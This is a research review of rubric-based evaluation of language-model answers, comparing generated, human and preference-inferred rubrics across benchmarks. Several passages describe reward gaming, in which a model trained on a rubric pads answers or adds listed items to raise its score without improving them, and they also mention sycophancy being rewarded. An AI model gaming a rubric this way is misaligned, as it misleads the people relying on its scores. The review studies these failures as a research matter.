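In a similar case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the generated one rewards correct arithmetic and so favors an answer that assumes a 3% rate. Neither generated rubric accounts for a problem with the request itself. This is particularly damaging on safety prompts, where the right answer may be a refusal. Judges using generated rubrics mostly scored 25% to 39% on these prompts, compared with about 90% or more for those using human rubrics.

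Extra computation did not improve machine-made rubrics much. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having a model revise its rubric also made little difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two randomly chosen human-written criteria.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models in law, found that generated rubrics did not consistently improve judging, probably because they were too generic to capture the legal issues. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, is more favorable to generated rubrics. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores under a human-revised reference by a weighted average of 0.115, about as much as scores under repeated GPT-5.1 rubrics differed from one another (0.120). But a revised rubric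 usually keeps much of its draft, so matching it is probably easier than matching one a person wrote from scratch. The human revisions also made the rubric stricter.

### Judges make mistakes even with a good rubric

On the 100-pair sample, people scored 92% with the human-written rubrics, and Gemini scored 83% with the same ones. Some of Gemini's remaining errors therefore come from how it applies the rubrics.

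One rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway for its better explanation. Another rubric required a real National Football League quarterback, and neither answer had one. The judge counted the other criteria and chose the answer that met four out of five, although the criterion it failed was essential. In a third case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge made up another to break the tie. The rubric arguably caused that last error, since it gave the judge no way to choose.

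The SQL prompt also appears among these examples, but here the judge wrongly chooses answer B, which has comments where the conversion code should be. The paper's two accounts of this prompt conflict, unless they describe different pairs of answers.

Judges may also rely less on a criterion than its author expects. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often kept the same decision when a criterion or an answer was reversed. A classifier could also predict the judges' verdicts to some extent from the rubric text alone.

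### Support Vector Rubrics: learning which criteria matter

The best result for inferred rubrics on RubricBench comes from *Support Vector Rubrics*, the June 2026 method that fits weights to a bank of criteria. The paper argues that generated rubrics describe a good answer in general, whereas a judge needs criteria that separate two answers of similar quality.

The method starts with about 36,600 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. As in ICAI, a language model proposes criteria for each pair (here two to six), and software merges near-duplicates. This leaves a shared bank of 1,024 criteria.

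For a new prompt, a small neural network called the selector selects the relevant criteria. Its only input is the words and two-word phrases in the prompt, so it can't tailor the rubric to the answers. It gives each criterion *i* a share *α<sub>i</sub>*. The shares add up to 1, and most are exactly zero. Each criterion also has a non-negative weight *w<sub>i</sub>* that is the same for every prompt.

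The judge then compares answers *a* and *b* on each selected criterion and produces a number *z<sub>i</sub>*. This starts at 1 if only *a* meets the criterion, −1 if only *b* does, and 0 if both or neither do. The judge also names the better answer on that criterion, which adds 0.25 for *a* or subtracts 0.25 for *b*. The margin between the answers is

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b)$$

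If *F* is positive, *a* wins. Suppose a user asks for a short, polite email. Answer A is a single paragraph, while answer B adds topics that the user didn't mention. With invented shares and weights, the calculation might look like this:

| Criterion | Share | Weight | *z* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the requested content | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Is polite | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
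| Gives complete information | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Margin | | | | +0.96 |

Answer A wins. If every criterion counted equally, the margin would be 1.25 − 0.25 − 1.25 = −0.25, and B would win.

Training adjusts the selector and the weights to reduce the average of ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>) over the pairs, with *a* as the preferred answer in each. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from ordinary reward models, with *F* in place of the difference between two scores, so the method is a kind of reward model whose inputs are verdicts on written criteria. A margin of 0.96 corresponds to a 72% chance that people prefer A. A penalty makes the selector less likely to pick similar criteria together.

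After each round of training, the software selects the pairs that the current criteria get wrong or get right by a margin of at most 0.2. The paper calls these support pairs, after support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends on the training examples closest to it. For each pair, a language model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The software then takes the inferior answer that comes closest to outscoring the preferred one and asks for criteria that would show it is worse.

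Each round includes pruning to limit the bank's growth. A criterion stays if it has enough weight, if the selector picks it often enough, or if it helps with enough hard pairs. The software then drops near-duplicates of higher-ranked criteria. The method stops after three rounds.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and six criteria per prompt, the method scores 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scores 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it generates itself. The difference between the human and inferred rubrics is only 3 of 1,147 pairs, far too few to show that either is better. The bank also works with four other judges that had no part in building it, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

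Safety is the main exception, with 83.8% for the inferred criteria and 92.5% for the human ones. The gap is about 7 pairs out of 80, but safety scores were also lower with the inferred criteria on two other tests. GPT-OSS-120B's score on safety questions fell from 91.4% without a rubric to 82.8% with the inferred criteria on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench2. HelpSteer3 contains few pairs about refusals, and only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety.

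### Most of the gain depends on the weights

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to see which of them mattered.

| Change to the method | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8 |
| No penalty for picking similar criteria | 81.1 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 79.7 |
| No newly written hard answers | 79.0 |
| No focus on hard pairs | 77.6 |
| Criteria describe a good answer instead of separating two | 73.5 |
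| Selected criteria all count equally | 64.3 |

With equal weights, the selected criteria are only 5.3 points better than a rubric the judge writes itself. The words of the criteria therefore account for a fairly small part of the improvement, and someone who edits only the words would leave most of what the method learned unchanged.

The criterion that the method ranks highest for the prompt gives 81.5% on its own. According to the paper, this is because a single point decides many hard pairs. That is plausible, and it would also help explain the equal-weight result. If one criterion usually gives the right answer, five others with the same weight can easily outweigh it.

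### How far can the 82.8% be trusted?

The judge is similarly accurate with both sets of criteria, but the inferred criteria do not reproduce the human ones. It was right only with the human rubrics on 155 pairs and only with the inferred criteria on 152, so the two sources disagree on 26.8% of the pairs. Both are right on 69.6%, barely more than the 68.8% expected if their errors were unrelated.

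In one disagreement, a user wanted help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. The inferred criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, but the human rubric correctly required the revised text. The bank of inferred criteria had no criterion for whether an answer did the requested task, so on coding questions, well-formatted but broken code could also win. Of the bank's 159 criteria about code, 118 concerned format. The human rubrics had different flaws. When a user wanted a simple email reply, the human rubric favored a longer answer that included topics the user hadn't asked for.

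Overlap between the training and test data may have raised the score, because HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. The team removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. This filter can miss reworded examples, and it would miss the savings question, which is only nine words long, unless it also checked the answers. Even without shared examples, pairs from the same collection probably reflect similar annotator habits. Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inferred criteria also beat the human ones in categories that seem to come from other datasets, such as a set of Python exercises. Measuring accuracy separately for each source would give a clearer answer.

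The selection of pairs may also have helped, though this is an inference the paper does not test. Zhang and colleagues kept many pairs because the worse answer was longer or looked more impressive. On such pairs, a criterion that penalizes padding will pick the better answer unusually often, whatever the topic.

The selector's choices of criteria fit this explanation. Almost half of RubricBench is about coding or science, but only 32 of the 45,693 selections were criteria specific to code, and only 2 were specific to science. Safety criteria made up 32% of selections, although only 7% of the prompts are about safety. The method therefore reached 83.4% on coding questions almost entirely with criteria that aren't specific to code. (The total of 45,693 is puzzling, since six criteria for each of 1,147 prompts would make 6,882 selections.) One could test the explanation by giving a judge the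 single criterion "contains nothing the user didn't ask for" and seeing how it scores.

The advantage also nearly disappears on more ordinary tests. GPT-OSS-120B averages 87.2% across RewardBench, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench with the inferred criteria and 87.0% with no rubric. A judge that already does this well has less room to improve, but its average falls to 78.5% with rubrics it generates itself, a drop that the inferred criteria avoid.

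Independent replications of the result are hard to find, and other methods that learn from preferences have scored well below it. In the same tests, Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge together, scored 48.6% on RubricBench, or 52.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

### Can a model improve its rubrics without human preferences?

If a model could find and fix the faults in its own rubrics, developers might not need preference data. Shen and colleagues introduced an early method for this, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), in February 2026. In their work, simple generated rubrics without such revision lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%, according to a survey by Chen and colleagues.

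RRD samples answers to the prompt from several models and drafts criteria from those answers. If too many of the answers meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. RRD discards a criterion if a weaker model's answer meets it and a stronger model's answer fails it, or if it overlaps with other criteria. One version then adjusts the weights so that related criteria don't dominate the score.

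Other teams have had mixed results with RRD. Support Vector Rubrics rebuilt it from the published description and measured 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly below the 59.0% for simple generated rubrics. Building the rubrics also took a lot of work, about 240 checks of sampled answers per prompt.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison between strong and weak models. Its method, from the company Handshake AI, writes five draft rubrics for a prompt and tests them on answers from GPT-5.1 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The "edge" of a criterion is the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do. If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

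It then looks for missing criteria in the rejected drafts and in prompt requirements that the rubric doesn't yet include. The model also writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might not catch, and a separate reviewer model lists the answer's defects. Next, the model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing. Useful findings become new criteria. Finally, the software removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, along with any that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The results reported here come from two rounds of adding and removing criteria.

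Rubricon's headline result is 9% better alignment with expert-written rubrics than the best alternative, which was RRD. To measure this, the team had eight models answer each prompt, ranked the answers with the generated rubric and with the expert one, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an answer's positions in the two rankings and *n* is the number of answers. As with Kendall's tau, identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Averaged over four benchmarks, Rubricon scored 0.428 and RRD 0.393, and the 9% is the relative difference between them. If there are no ties, the root mean square of *d*, which is an answer's typical distance from its place in the expert ranking, is about 2.4 places with Rubricon, 2.5 with RRD and 3.2 with a random order. The improvement is small, and the rankings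 still differ a lot from the experts'. Rubrics written by different experts would not agree perfectly either, as the clinicians in the Hyperscribe study showed.

Rubricon uses no preference labels, but it received expert material on two of the four benchmarks. It was given experts' step-by-step reasoning for the finance and law questions in PRBench and an expert's example answer for each HealthBench question. RRD received the same material, so the comparison between them is fair, but the absolute scores are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

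On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, counting only the comparisons (about half) in which the two scores differed by more than 0.10. A general-purpose AI agent that could build rubrics by any method reached 59.3% on the same measure. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 82.8% for Support Vector Rubrics, but they provide no evidence that refinement without preference data closes the gap on these pairs.

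Extra computation did improve alignment with the experts, though. Pooling all five drafts raised the average correlation from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.402, but required 103 criteria per prompt. Rubricon did better with 32. These results qualify the conclusion in the survey by Chen and colleagues that more computation cannot close the gap between generated and human rubrics. More computation may help when the model tests criteria on actual answers. Tkachenko and colleagues found that training on Rubricon's rubrics produced a better medical model than training on RRD's, but they still recommend that experts review every rubric.

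### Replacing people's preferences with a model's

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) create their own comparisons. Their method starts with an empty rubric and proposes one criterion at a time. A language model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones, then edits the answer just enough to break the new criterion. If another model, the comparator, prefers the original answer, the criterion passes its first test.

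This test alone would let through too many unnecessary criteria. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing both steps leaves a bare "29," which looks worse because it has no explanation. So the method also generates the best possible answer that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3." When the model edits that answer to include a second step, the comparator finds no improvement, so the method rejects the criterion.

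On nine question sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench, judges averaged 79.2% with these rubrics and 71.1% with rubrics from a single prompt. The version of RRD without adjusted weights reached 71.6%. The new method's score fell to 76.1% without the second test, and to 74.3% when the comparator read the rubrics themselves instead of answers that followed them.

Reading a rubric was a poor way for a model to find the rubric's faults. In a separate experiment, the team added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the rubrics' text and 91% of the time from answers written to fit each version. People who review rubrics might also benefit from seeing such answers.

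The method still depends on preferences, in this case the comparator's. If the comparator prefers confident answers to impossible requests, it will approve criteria that reward them. Rubricon and RRD are similarly vulnerable to any fault that the stronger model has more often than the weaker one. Yang and colleagues' main experiments don't compare their rubrics with human-written ones, so they can't show whether the comparator misses the same faults as people or different ones.

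*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) illustrates this risk. When its procedure clarified existing rubrics without human labels, judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. Correcting standards that models share may therefore require human preferences or other evidence of what people want.

### Preference data does not guarantee expert criteria

Preference data has not reliably produced rubrics like experts', either. In Rubricon's tests, the trained rubric writer from OpenRubrics averaged a correlation of only 0.17 with the expert rankings, while a first draft from GPT-5.1 averaged 0.36. GPT-5.1 had an advantage because it is a much larger model and also saw example answers and, on some benchmarks, material from experts. *GenRubric* (2026) reports a similarly low figure, 0.22, for another trained rubric writer, RubricARROW, on 700 queries with expert rubrics.

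*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares the same rubric writer before and after further training on preferences. A small model first learns to write rubrics by imitating a larger one that sees only the prompt. It is then rewarded whenever a judge using its rubric scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. This second stage raised preference accuracy but reduced the rubrics' agreement with expert-written ones.

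This may be because the rubric writer is rewarded for helping the judge choose between two answers. If both answers to a medical question mention the emergency number, the writer gains nothing by including a criterion that requires it, even though a doctor might consider that criterion the most important on the list.

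## What does preference data leave out, and what errors does it bring in?

A preference pair records which answer someone chose, but not why they chose it or how much better it was. Criteria inferred from these pairs can therefore predict people's choices and still reward the wrong things.

### Why a choice does not reveal its reason

Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs of answers to medical questions. The table sorts the pairs by how the preferred answer differed from the rejected one.

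| The preferred answer is | Pairs | "Longer" is right | "More accurate" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and more accurate | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| More accurate but shorter | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Longer but less accurate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both criteria have a preference accuracy of 90%, so this measure can't show which one the annotators followed. They may have cared about medical accuracy and made ten mistakes, or they may have liked long answers and made ten exceptions. More pairs like the first 80 wouldn't help, because both criteria explain all of them. Only the 20 pairs in which the criteria conflict are informative, and an even split in so small a sample is compatible with annotators favoring medical accuracy in anywhere from 27% to 73% of such choices. The difference matters a lot in training, because a policy can earn points for length by padding.

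*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wants small classes, although Brown also comes first in the alphabet. Common sense rules out alphabetical order as the reason, and a language model that proposes criteria would probably rule it out too. An answer's length is harder to dismiss as a reason for preferring it, because people sometimes do want a longer answer.

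One way to separate length from accuracy is to collect pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a related test for reward models, padding correct answers to math questions to an average of 477 words while keeping them correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) searches existing Chatbot Arena votes for pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. These pairs are good for testing whether a reward model favors length, but they are unsuitable as the only source for a rubric, because "prefer the shorter answer" would predict every choice.

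An expert's comment, such as "the dose in the second paragraph is wrong," gives the reason directly. An expert can also read the inferred criteria and veto one such as "longer." Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a form of veto in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. A language model proposed ten possible reasons for each kind of choice, such as a taste for emotional depth in movies. After each choice, participants saw what the system had inferred about them and could confirm, remove or change it. Limiting the system to the ten reasons improved its predictions of new choices, and the participants' corrections could improve them further. The participants were correcting inferences about themselves, whereas a doctor who vetoes a criterion inferred from other people's choices is deciding what should count, whether or not it influenced those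 choices.

### What 51 lawyers preferred

*JudgmentBench*, the study of lawyers' rubric scores and side-by-side comparisons, shows the same problem in real data. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write versions at three levels of quality, "excellent," "good" and "intermediate," which differed in qualities such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Comparisons outperformed rubric scores by a much wider margin once the team pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task.

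| Agreement with the intended order | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favor the better version | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Comparisons also did better with all eight language models the team tried as judges. The correlation of 0.908 makes the individual lawyers look more reliable than they were, because pooling their judgments cancels individual errors. Yang and colleagues point out that even judges who are right 51% of the time will produce a nearly perfect ranking if there are enough of them.

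But the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To separate the two, the team kept the excellent versions and replaced the weaker ones with new versions that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again, and the excellent version's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If *L* is the advantage that comes with length and *Q* is the rest of the excellent version's advantage, then

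$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so with equal lengths the lawyers would have picked the excellent version about 57% of the time. This is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different sets of judgments, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The calculation assumes that the new versions changed only in length, but the added text may have contained useful analysis. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage that doesn't depend on length could be from 6% to 57%.

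A method that infers criteria from the original comparisons would have almost no way to distinguish depth from length.

### A taste for length and format

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for such habits in seven preference datasets. Its software finds recurring differences between paired answers, and a language model describes each difference in words. A regression then estimates how each difference relates to people's choices, holding answer length constant. On Chatbot Arena, answers with headings, lists or bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than answers without them.

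These habits vary in strength between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and length alone could not separate the two. But a reward model can turn a small bias into a large one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added falsely labeled pairs to a set of 71,600. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the "preferred" answer was a bold copy of the rejected one, and in another 1.4% it was in list form. An ordinary reward model trained on this data favored bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out the biased pairs reduced this bias, but the reward model then did substantially worse on a general benchmark.

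Inverse Constitutional AI is partly protected against this because it discards criteria that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. This filter would remove a pattern confined to 1% of the data, but it would also remove a criterion about a rare emergency.

### Rare but serious matters

Preference data counts a fatal omission and a clumsy sentence equally, as one lost comparison each. Suppose that one pair in 200 depends on whether the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A random sample of 70 pairs, the number Xie and colleagues used to infer their rubric, would include such a pair only about 30% of the time. In a larger dataset, leaving this criterion out of the rubric would lower preference accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A doctor would still give it a high weight, because missing an emergency can kill someone.

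A dataset also can't measure a preference for a feature if its paired answers never differ in that feature. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

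Collecting more votes won't necessarily make inferred criteria safer, because voters sometimes prefer the harmful answer. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point drop in win rate, and the winning answer was often toxic. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that general arena votes do not actively favor less harmful answers or ethical considerations, unlike the other datasets it examined. Support Vector Rubrics learned from data with few refusals, and its weaker safety results fit this pattern.

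### Errors that annotators can't see

If annotators can't tell which one of the two answers in each of 40 pairs gives the correct dose, and they choose at random, the criterion "gives the correct dose" will predict only about 20 of their choices, even if the judge applies it correctly. A method that keeps only predictive criteria will discard it. If the wrong answers also sound more confident and the annotators like confidence, the correct dose will even appear to count against an answer.

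There is some evidence that people reward confidence. In the analysis by Movva and colleagues, the win rate was 14 points lower for HH-RLHF answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 8 points higher for definitive, unqualified answers on Reddit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also notes that annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them.

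Hiring experts should help with factual errors, but *JudgmentBench* shows that experts can still respond to superficial features. It doesn't test how well they catch errors, because the weaker versions came from instructions to be less thorough and precise, not from planted mistakes. A better test would have specialists and laypeople judge the same pairs, with known errors in some of the answers.

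### One rubric for people who disagree

If 60 of 100 users want bullet points and 40 want paragraphs, a shared rubric that rewards bullet points will be wrong for the other 40. Combining datasets can cause the same problem. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favored jokes and informal language, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them.

One response is to keep the same criteria but learn different weights for each person. Movva and colleagues did this with the Community Alignment dataset, and a few examples per annotator were enough to improve predictions of that person's other choices. A developer can restrict the personal weights to criteria such as the use of bullet points, so that users don't get answers that only confirm their political views.

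In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer a separate rubric for each user from that user's past writing instead of from preference pairs. A model reads several of the user's texts and proposes criteria, and the software keeps only those that the user's texts consistently meet. Further training rewards the model when its rubric scores another of the user's texts above AI imitations of it. The table shows how often a text met every criterion in the user's rubric, for one of the method's two main versions.

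| Type of text | User's own | Best AI imitation | AI without the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics distinguish a person's writing clearly from generic AI text but barely from the best imitations, perhaps partly because those imitations are good. The method produced a usable rubric for at least 99% of users, compared with 49% to 75% for the same small model without the extra training.

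It is less clear that these rubrics would help a chatbot please the same users, because someone who writes two-line product reviews may still want a thorough answer to a medical question.

### Learning from comments

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) infers criteria from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from the comments, then uses it to predict the comment on each passage and lists the criteria behind each prediction. A judge scores the predictions from 0 to 10 according to whether they raise the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail. Because each score is linked to specific criteria, the model can revise the ones that led to poor predictions. It does this for ten rounds, and the team picks the rubric that works best on separate validation data.

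The table shows scores on texts that the system had not used for learning.

| Source of comments | No rubric | First draft | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real) | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays (real) | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats (synthetic) | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six expert fields (synthetic), average | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

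Most of the overall gain comes from the synthetic comments, which a language model wrote from an existing rubric, so there was an orderly set of criteria to recover. The gains were under one point on comments from real reviewers, who are less systematic.

The refined rubrics are still informative. The one for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine, including one that penalizes literature reviews for listing papers without comparing them. All the proposal comments came from a single reviewer, so some of the criteria may reflect that person's habits. When a model revised weak drafts in the six expert fields, its revisions met 4.30 more reference criteria than the drafts if it used the refined rubrics, and 3.41 more if it had no rubric.

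Comments narrow down the reason for a judgment, but people don't always know why they prefer something. Movva and colleagues compared annotators' written explanations with the differences their software had found in the same pairs. They found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of these differences, compared with 33% when the differences were chosen from those absent in the pair.

### Learning from ratings and user behavior

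Many developers lack expert comments but have ratings, thumbs up or down, or records of whether users accepted a suggestion. *AutoMetrics*, by Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses this feedback to choose and weight criteria. A language model writes 17 candidate measures for a task, most of them single criteria or short rubrics for a judge. The software adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing measures and keeps the 30 that seem most relevant. It then fits weights to the human feedback and selects five.

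The fitting method is partial least squares, which copes with many overlapping measures and few ratings. In the version the team uses, the weights are

$$w=\frac{X^{\top}y}{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert}$$

where *X* holds the standardized scores on each measure and *y* holds the ratings, with their average subtracted. Each measure's weight is therefore proportional to its own covariance with the ratings. If "longer" and "more accurate" follow the ratings equally closely, they get equal weight, so this method does not solve the problem in the 100-pair example.

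The table compares *AutoMetrics* with the best alternative for each task, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The figures are Kendall's tau with the human signal.

| Task | Human signal | Best alternative | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Chatbot answers | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Simplified sentences | Rating from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
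| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

*AutoMetrics* performed best on every task, but only the first gap is large. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, however, its correlation on travel plans, a dataset of only 72 examples, was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for a simple judging prompt. Performance leveled off at around 80 ratings in the three datasets large enough to test this, so the method doesn't need many ratings.

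With so few ratings, some measures will fit them by chance. Ryan and colleagues recommend that domain experts remove misleading measures that the software misses. They also found that measures built with one judge model worked less well with another, so a developer who changes judges should repeat the process.

### What experts miss and what inferred criteria can expose

Rubrics written by experts also miss things. In *JudgmentBench*, about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, even though the versions came from different quality levels. The rubric for a task about a deposition, for example, awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript, so it can miss differences in depth or judgment. Other rubrics might have distinguished the versions better.

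Written criteria can also favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a rubric-based training experiment in which 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that require an answer to contain something. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria.

Inferred criteria can also reveal preferences that a reward model would learn unnoticed, such as Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals. Once Movva and colleagues had a description of this dislike, they could find the harmful examples and relabel them. This raised the reward model's safety score on RewardBench2 by 37% without lowering its overall performance. Inverse Constitutional AI similarly found criteria that favor wordy answers.

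Such descriptions do not reveal every bias, though. When Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices using only the features they could describe, they achieved, on average, 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. The remaining third may include legitimate preferences that are hard to put into words and biases that no one has noticed.

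## Does a higher score on a machine-made rubric mean a better answer?

A rubric can rank existing answers correctly even if its criteria have little to do with what makes an answer good. Suppose a rubric for the insulin question awards points for naming three types of insulin. Strong models tend to write thorough answers, so they will probably name the types and also help with the patient's fear of needles. The rubric then ranks strong models above weak ones, as a doctor would. But if a developer trains a weak model to score higher on this rubric, the easiest way to raise the score is to add the list of types, which doesn't help with the patient's fear.

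A rubric used for ranking only needs criteria that good answers tend to meet. When a rubric is used to train a model, meeting the criteria has to make the answer better, and the rubric has to work on answers that don't exist yet, including strange ones the model would write only because they score well.

### Three ways to check a rubric against an expert's

In their October 2026 study, Skalnes and colleagues compare three ways to check a generated rubric against an expert's rubric for the same question.

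One is to match the criteria by meaning. A language model rates the similarity of each generated criterion to each expert criterion from 0 to 9. Averaging the best match for every expert criterion, and dividing by 9, gives the recall *R*. Doing the same for every generated criterion gives the precision *P*. The overall score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The result depends heavily on what counts as similar. The generated rubrics in the study scored about 0.5 under one definition, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

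Another way is to score the same answers with the expert rubric and the generated one and correlate the scores, as in the tests of Rubricon. The correlation depends on which answers the researcher picks, and it changed when the team used answers from a different set of models. Even when the correlation is high, editing answers to meet the generated rubric may do little to raise their expert scores. In the team's invented example, the two rubrics' scores correlate almost perfectly, but editing the answers to meet every generated criterion raises the share of expert criteria they meet by only 0.125.

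By these older methods, the rubrics from all three generators looked mediocre, and most of the differences between generators were not statistically significant.

The third way is to change an answer so that its score on one rubric moves, then see whether its score on the other moves too. Skalnes and colleagues call this interventional transfer.

### Editing answers to pass or fail a rubric

The team had GPT-5.6-Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5) each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing an answer. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers as little as possible to make them meet every criterion in a rubric or fail every one. A judge checked the edited answers against the other rubric. The study treats both rubrics as checklists and ignores the points.

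Suppose the expert rubric has *n* criteria, and the answer meets *a* of them before the edit and *b* afterwards. The transfer is

$$Q_{\text{pass}}=\frac{b-a}{n-a},\qquad Q_{\text{fail}}=\frac{a-b}{a}$$

*Q*<sub>pass</sub> is the net gain as a share of the criteria the answer could still gain, and *Q*<sub>fail</sub> is the net loss as a share of those it could lose. For each measure, the team sums the numerators and denominators separately over all the questions, then divides.

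Here is an invented example in which an answer about insulin has been edited to pass a generated rubric:

| Expert criterion | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | meets | meets |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | meets | fails |
| Addresses the fear of needles | fails | meets |
| Says when to call the doctor | fails | fails |

The answer began to meet one criterion and stopped meeting another, so *Q*<sub>pass</sub> = (2 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0. Without the loss, *Q*<sub>pass</sub> would have been 0.5. A transfer of zero can therefore mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses canceled out.

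The actual results differed sharply between the two directions:

| Edit to the answer | Measured change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert criteria lost | 55–70% |
| Fail the expert rubric | Generated criteria lost | 40–65% |
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert criteria gained | 11% with Opus-5's rubrics, not significant with the others |
| Pass the expert rubric | Generated criteria gained | Significant only with Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

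For these answers, a falling score on a generated rubric was good evidence that the answer had become worse by the expert's standards, but a rising score was only weak evidence that it had improved. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are useful here mainly for detecting drops in quality. Which model wrote the best rubrics depended on how they were used. Opus-5's rubrics were significantly better targets than Qwen3.8-27B's, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were the best at detecting answers that failed the expert rubric.

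Part of the contrast may come from the size of the edits. GPT-5.6-Terra cut its answers to 42% of their original length on average to fail every generated criterion, while edits to pass a rubric were much smaller. An answer that loses more than half its text will do worse on almost any medical rubric.

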